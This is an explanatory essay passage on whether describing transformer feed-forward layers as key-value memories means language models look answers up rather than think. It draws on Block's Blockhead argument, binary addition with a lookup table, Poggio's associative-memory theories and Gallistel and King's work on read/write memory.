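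The opposite mistake can happen with facts. Accuracy fell little or not at all on questions about very common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on questions about company chief executives. The ranking of relations by how common they are is only approximate. The fact that Paris is France's largest city is just as arbitrary as the name of a company's chief executive, but it comes up far more often. So curvature seems to sort directions by how many inputs use them, which often, but not always, matches the distinction between storing and computing.

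The high scores for logic also call for caution. As an example of improved reasoning after the edit, the paper gives an exercise with the words "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". Both versions of the model split the exercise at the word "and". The original model then joins the two parts with "or", wrongly evaluates the first part as true and reaches the wrong answer. The edited model keeps the "and" but makes the same mistake about the first part. Its answer is right only because the second part is false, which makes the whole expression false regardless of the first. One example can't explain all the test results, but it shows that a right answer after the edit is not always evidence of intact reasoning.

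Curvature has a similar limit in image generators. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how sharply the error changes with the input image instead of the weights. The model starts to memorise at the point in training when this curvature begins to differ between training images and unseen ones. But the curvature for an individual image doesn't show how many copies of it the training data contained.

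## Does the key-value description show that a system looks things up instead of thinking?

The idea that lookup is the opposite of thought is persuasive largely because of a machine described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981). The machine could hold up its end of any hour-long conversation just by searching a tape. People who hear that two-thirds of a language model's parameters are a "memory" can easily picture the model as a machine of this kind.

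### A machine that stores every conversation

Block was arguing against a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people. Block thought judges were too easy to fool. His example was a program of about 200 lines by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. So Block removed the judge and strengthened the definition, making a system intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

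The machine is a counterexample to this definition. The number of sequences of sentences that someone could type within an hour is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers picks out all the sequences that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and records them on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the sequences that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator then types C, the machine finds the sequences that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

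The machine meets the definition, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even if only one of them were intelligent.

Part of the trouble is that the programmers thought of all the clever replies. Block compares the machine to a chess player who looks brilliant against two grandmasters at once because he copies each one's moves against the other. But he adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if the tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident. Block says the machine lacks "richness" of information processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles to solve problems and learn, though he admits he can't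 say much more about what richness is. He allows that Martians with very different minds from ours could be intelligent, as long as they didn't work like the tape machine.

### Replies to Block

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. For an hour's conversation of 100 sentences, there are then 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the definition is meant to state what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible.

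The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested putting the limit into the definition when he responded to an earlier version of the paper in 1978. A system that replied sensibly would count as intelligent only if it also avoided an exponential explosion, in which each extra step of a task multiplies the resources needed. Block replies that this condition concerns the system's internal processing, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism. He also finds the condition ambiguous, because it could require a system either to postpone the explosion for long enough or to avoid it altogether. A smaller version of his machine, with fewer stored conversations and some of Weizenbaum's tricks, might meet the first requirement, while people might not meet the second.

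The first of these answers seems right, but Dennett's point is still useful for real systems. Their storage is limited, so a system that copes with far more situations than it could list must be doing something other than listing them.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine isn't intelligent but argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour. If so, the example proves nothing about internal processes. Block had tried to rule out this objection by extending the machine to a robot. If the robot's senses register only a finite number of different signals, programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of signals it might receive, and the robot would then act as a person would in every situation. A critic who blames the machine's behaviour has to say what the robot's behaviour still lacks.

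### The argument from memory

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, apply Block's example to systems like GPT-4. If such models could only reproduce their training data, they write, they would be "Blockheads come to life". They treat this as a null hypothesis, an unflattering explanation to keep until the evidence refutes it. Researchers who study animals similarly assume that a clever-looking act is a reflex or conditioned response until they can rule that out. Millière and Buckner think the evidence refutes the Blockhead hypothesis, because language models can also blend patterns from their training data into new outputs.

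Tomaso Poggio of MIT came closer to endorsing the hypothesis in his memo *From Associative Memories to Powerful Machines*. An associative memory returns one stored pattern when given another. Poggio wrote that today's deep networks resemble such memories and "can be regarded as approximating look-up tables", and that these networks are not powerful enough to account for language or logic. In March 2021 he joined a panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines on whether deep networks are "just" associative memories.

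An argument that starts from the key-value description might go as follows:

1. A transformer's feed-forward layers are key-value memories.
2. To read a memory is to look something up.
3. So a transformer looks its answers up.
4. A system that looks its answers up doesn't think, as Block's machine shows.
5. So a transformer doesn't think.

The argument uses "memory" in two senses. In step 1 it means the key-value formula, but in step 4 it has to mean a store of finished answers like Block's tape. If it means the formula throughout, steps 1 and 2 are true, but step 3 means only that a transformer multiplies vectors by weights, and Block's example is irrelevant to that. If it means a store of finished answers, step 4 is plausible, but step 1 becomes a claim about particular trained layers that the algebra can't establish. For single cells that claim looks mostly false, since in the model Geva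 and colleagues studied, a layer's top word matched no single cell's top word for at least about 68% of inputs.

Step 1 is also true of every two-layer network, so it can't separate networks that think from networks that don't. Someone could consistently reply that no system made of such layers thinks, but describing the layers as memory doesn't show that. They would need a separate argument about what these networks can't do.

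Human memory may also work with keys and values, as Gershman and colleagues propose, but few readers would conclude that people don't think. Block considered a more extreme possibility, that people process information exactly as his machine does. He wasn't sure what he would say about human intelligence in that case, but he thought the experimental evidence was overwhelmingly against this possibility.

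### Adding with a table of eight entries

Step 3 has another fault. Even if every feed-forward layer were a lookup table in the strictest sense, it wouldn't follow that the whole transformer looked its answers up. Addition shows why. To add two binary numbers, we work from right to left, one column at a time, and the only knowledge we need is this table:

| First digit | Second digit | Carry in | Write | Carry out |
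|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To add 11 and 6 in binary, we write them as 1011 and 0110. The rightmost column has the digits 1 and 0 and no carry, so we write 1 and carry 0. The second column has 1 and 1, so we write 0 and carry 1. The third has 0 and 1 with a carry of 1, and the fourth has 1 and 0 with a carry of 1, so for both we write 0 and carry 1. The last carry gives a 1 in the fifth column. The result is 10001, which is 17.

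Every step was a lookup, but the answer, 17, isn't in the table. The same eight entries are enough to add numbers of any length, while a table listing every sum of two 64-digit binary numbers would need 2¹²⁸ entries, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Changing one entry in that larger table would spoil only one sum, but changing one of the eight would spoil every sum in which that combination of digits comes up.

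A feed-forward layer can hold the small table exactly. The layer encodes the digit 1 as 1 and the digit 0 as −1, and each of its eight ReLU cells has one of the eight combinations as its key, with a bias of −2. For the digits 1 and 1 with no carry, the input is (1, 1, −1). Its dot product with the matching key is 3, so that cell has a coefficient of 1. Its dot product with every other key is at most 1, so the other cells are off. The matching cell's value is (−1, 1), which means "write 0, carry 1". This layer is a memory with one readable entry per cell, and it is also part of a system that calculates.

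General-purpose computation has the same structure. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, moves along a tape of symbols and looks up each step in a finite table. For each combination of current state and symbol read, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The machine still computes its final answer, so a system can look up every step without looking up the answer.

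Addition works because the procedure uses the table repeatedly and passes on the carry. In an ordinary transformer, a token's vector goes through each feed-forward layer once, and each layer has its own weights. But the model adds each token it produces to the text and then runs all its layers again. A layer with the eight-entry table could therefore help with every digit of a long sum, if attention brought it the right digits and the carry. In *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, Poggio (2026) argues that associative memories can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. He compares such a machine to a transformer, treating the keys and values of attention as the memory and the feed-forward layer as the part that updates the machine's state. The book is a draft that Poggio wrote with the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT, so its proofs deserve less trust than reviewed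 ones.

None of this shows that a transformer thinks. An adding machine doesn't think either, at least in Block's sense.

### The opposite mistake

The fact that every network fits the key-value formula also doesn't show that a given network computes its answers. The formula describes both the 201-cell table for |x|, which stores its answers, and the two-cell rule, which computes them. A particular layer may therefore turn out to store its answers.

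Neural networks have plenty of capacity to memorize answers. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned the labels of millions of examples even though the labels were random, so there was no rule to learn. They add that GPT-4's training data probably ran to trillions of tokens and contained many potential pairs of questions and answers. If a test question was among them, a correct answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. This problem, known as data contamination, can make a model's test scores misleading even if the other questions weren't in its training data.

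A model can write out the steps of an addition while recalling the result of each step, so written steps don't prove that it is computing either. Such recall may be why the edit by Merullo and colleagues made the sum in a word problem wrong but left the written steps intact.

Whether a model looks up an answer or computes it can depend on the size of the pieces it stores. For decimal addition, one model might store the 100 sums of two single digits and carry between columns, while another might store all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Both contain a lookup table and correctly add 47 and 38, but only the second stores that sum as a fact. To add 347 and 238, the second model also needs a procedure, which can use its larger table to work through the numbers two digits at a time. So whether a model looks up or computes may have no single answer, even for one kind of problem.

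### Lookup that works on new inputs

So far, the argument has set lookup against intelligence. Poggio (1990), in *A Theory of How the Brain Might Work*, suggested that the brain may learn to recognise objects with an extension of lookup tables. He called the theory quite speculative. It says that the brain contains many modules that learn from examples to approximate a function, and that each module works like a HyperBF network, a relative of the following formula:

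f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ φ(‖x − xᵢ‖)

Here xᵢ is a stored example, ‖x − xᵢ‖ is its distance from the new input x, φ is typically a bell-shaped function that falls as the distance grows, and aᵢ is a learned weight. A HyperBF network also learns which differences between inputs count towards the distance.

Suppose a small network of this kind stores three views of a face, turned by 0°, 40° and 80°, and should output 1 whenever it is shown that face. Each unit's response is exp(−(d/40)²), where d is the difference in degrees between the input and the unit's stored view. Weights of 0.846, 0.378 and 0.846 then give an output of 1 for each stored view. For a view at 20°, which is not stored, the responses are 0.779, 0.779 and 0.105, and the output is about 1.04. For the back of the head, at 180°, the output is about 0.002. An ordinary table with the same three entries would return nothing for either view.

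*Sigma-Pi Learning*, a paper from around the same time, proposes a similar hypothesis about the cerebral cortex, in which output neurons learn as "locally-generalizing lookup tables". If either theory were right, some human perception would be lookup by similarity. This would still be lookup in the sense that what the system has stored determines what it can recognise. The dispute would then be about whether such lookup is enough for intelligence.

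Poggio (2026), in *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution*, goes further and calls associative memory the primitive operation from which intelligence emerges. In this account, evolution began with reflexes that connect a stimulus to a movement, then made the connections adjustable and stacked them into circuits with feedback, until planning, abstraction and language became possible. He had already suggested in his earlier memo that recurrence and hidden states can turn lookup tables into powerful computing machines, so this is less of a reversal than it may seem. A single association isn't enough in either work, but the later paper emphasizes more what many associations can do together.

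Poggio also tries to connect his theory to transformers. Since

‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2q·k

a query is closest to the key with the largest dot product if all the vectors have the same length. Attention then gives exactly the same weights as a HyperBF network whose responses add up to 1. For feed-forward layers the match is looser, because a ReLU coefficient keeps growing as the input moves further along the key, while a bell-shaped unit responds most strongly to its own stored centre.

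To test the idea, researchers replaced both the attention and the feed-forward parts of a small image model with HyperBF modules. Poggio reports that the modified model reached 75.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 75.6% for the ordinary version. On two harder collections, the gaps were 1.6 and 0.9 percentage points. Such benchmarks measure accuracy on images kept out of training, so modules that compare an input with learned centres can classify new images about as well as the usual modules. But as with the replacement experiment in the 2017 transformer paper, similar scores don't show that the ordinary model works the same way.

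### Tables and procedures

The cognitive scientists Randy Gallistel and Adam Philip King treat the difference between a table and a procedure as basic. A chapter of their book *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009) describes types of machine. It starts with lookup tables, adds a memory for the machine's current state, which gives a finite-state machine, and then adds registers, in which a machine can store numbers and retrieve them later.

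Binary arithmetic shows how memory extends what a lookup table can do. On its own, the eight-entry table can add only three digits. A machine that also stores the carry can add two numbers of any length, provided the digits arrive in pairs from the right. It can't multiply numbers of any length in this way, whatever its table, because the partial results eventually outgrow its fixed number of states. To multiply, it also needs somewhere to write those results and read them back.

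Gallistel argues that brains must have such a read/write memory. The Brain Science Podcast's *Memory*, an interview with him, presents animal experiments as the main support and says that neural networks lack this type of memory. *Challenging Neuroscience to Explain Cognition* (2010), a critical review of Gallistel and King's book, accuses them of attacking a straw man. It says that most cognitive neuroscientists do believe the brain represents the world, and that it isn't clear that the mechanisms they study are too weak to explain cognition.

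A feed-forward layer doesn't meet Gallistel and King's standard of a read/write memory. Its weights stay fixed while the model is in use, so the model can read from it but can't write to it. This is a better objection than the one from the word "lookup", because it is based on something the layer can't do. But it applies only to the layer. A transformer also writes tokens into its own text, and attention can find them again by matching keys computed from that text. The transformer can't erase what it has written, but it can write a corrected version later. Gallistel and King wrote eight years before the transformer was introduced, and whether they would accept this as a read/write memory depends on how exact they would want the addressing to be.

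Poggio and Gallistel disagree less than they seem to, because both think a table alone is not enough. Poggio treats what must be added as a further development of associative memory, whereas Gallistel and King think a memory that a procedure can write to and read from is a different kind of mechanism, and that neuroscience has not yet found it.

### Problems set after training

If a model solves a problem written after its training finished, it can't have used the simplest form of lookup, which is retrieving that same problem and its stored answer. It may still have recalled a very similar problem, and with trillions of tokens of training data, it is hard to be sure there wasn't one.

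Arithmetic is a cleaner test, because anyone can produce new problems at random. There are so many pairs of 64-digit binary numbers that a random pair has practically no chance of appearing in any training data, and no table of them would fit in a model. If a model without a calculator repeatedly gets such sums right, it has some kind of procedure for addition. The addition network of Yip and colleagues passed a small version of this test on pairs it hadn't seen in either order. Failure is harder to interpret, because a procedure that gets each digit right 99% of the time will get a whole 64-digit sum right only about half the time. A model can therefore fail many long sums without having memorised anything.

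By the same counting, no language model is a literal Blockhead. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. By Block's admittedly arbitrary figure, there are 10¹⁵ sensible opening sentences of 20 words, over 60 times the number of bits, so the model couldn't store even a one-bit reply to each. Each further sentence multiplies the number of conversations by 10¹⁵. A model could still store answers to the most common questions and handle the rest with crude tricks, as Block's smaller machine does, so unusual questions are more revealing than common ones.

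In Block's view, success with new problems could never settle whether a system thinks. His machine can answer a question that nobody has asked before, because the programmers included every question that anyone could type. He accepts that people normally judge intelligence by performance, but argues that performance can mislead. It misleads less when a system has known limits on its storage, because a good record on new problems is then evidence about how the system works inside.

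That evidence would count against lookup, but Block doesn't think a system must be intelligent just because it isn't a lookup table. Near the end of his paper, he imagines a computer that stores no replies. It is given the position and velocity of every particle in your body, and it calculates what your fingers would type in response to the light from your screen. With an immense amount of calculation, it would give the same answers you would, even to new questions. Block thinks this computer arguably isn't intelligent either, though he says his argument for this is incomplete.
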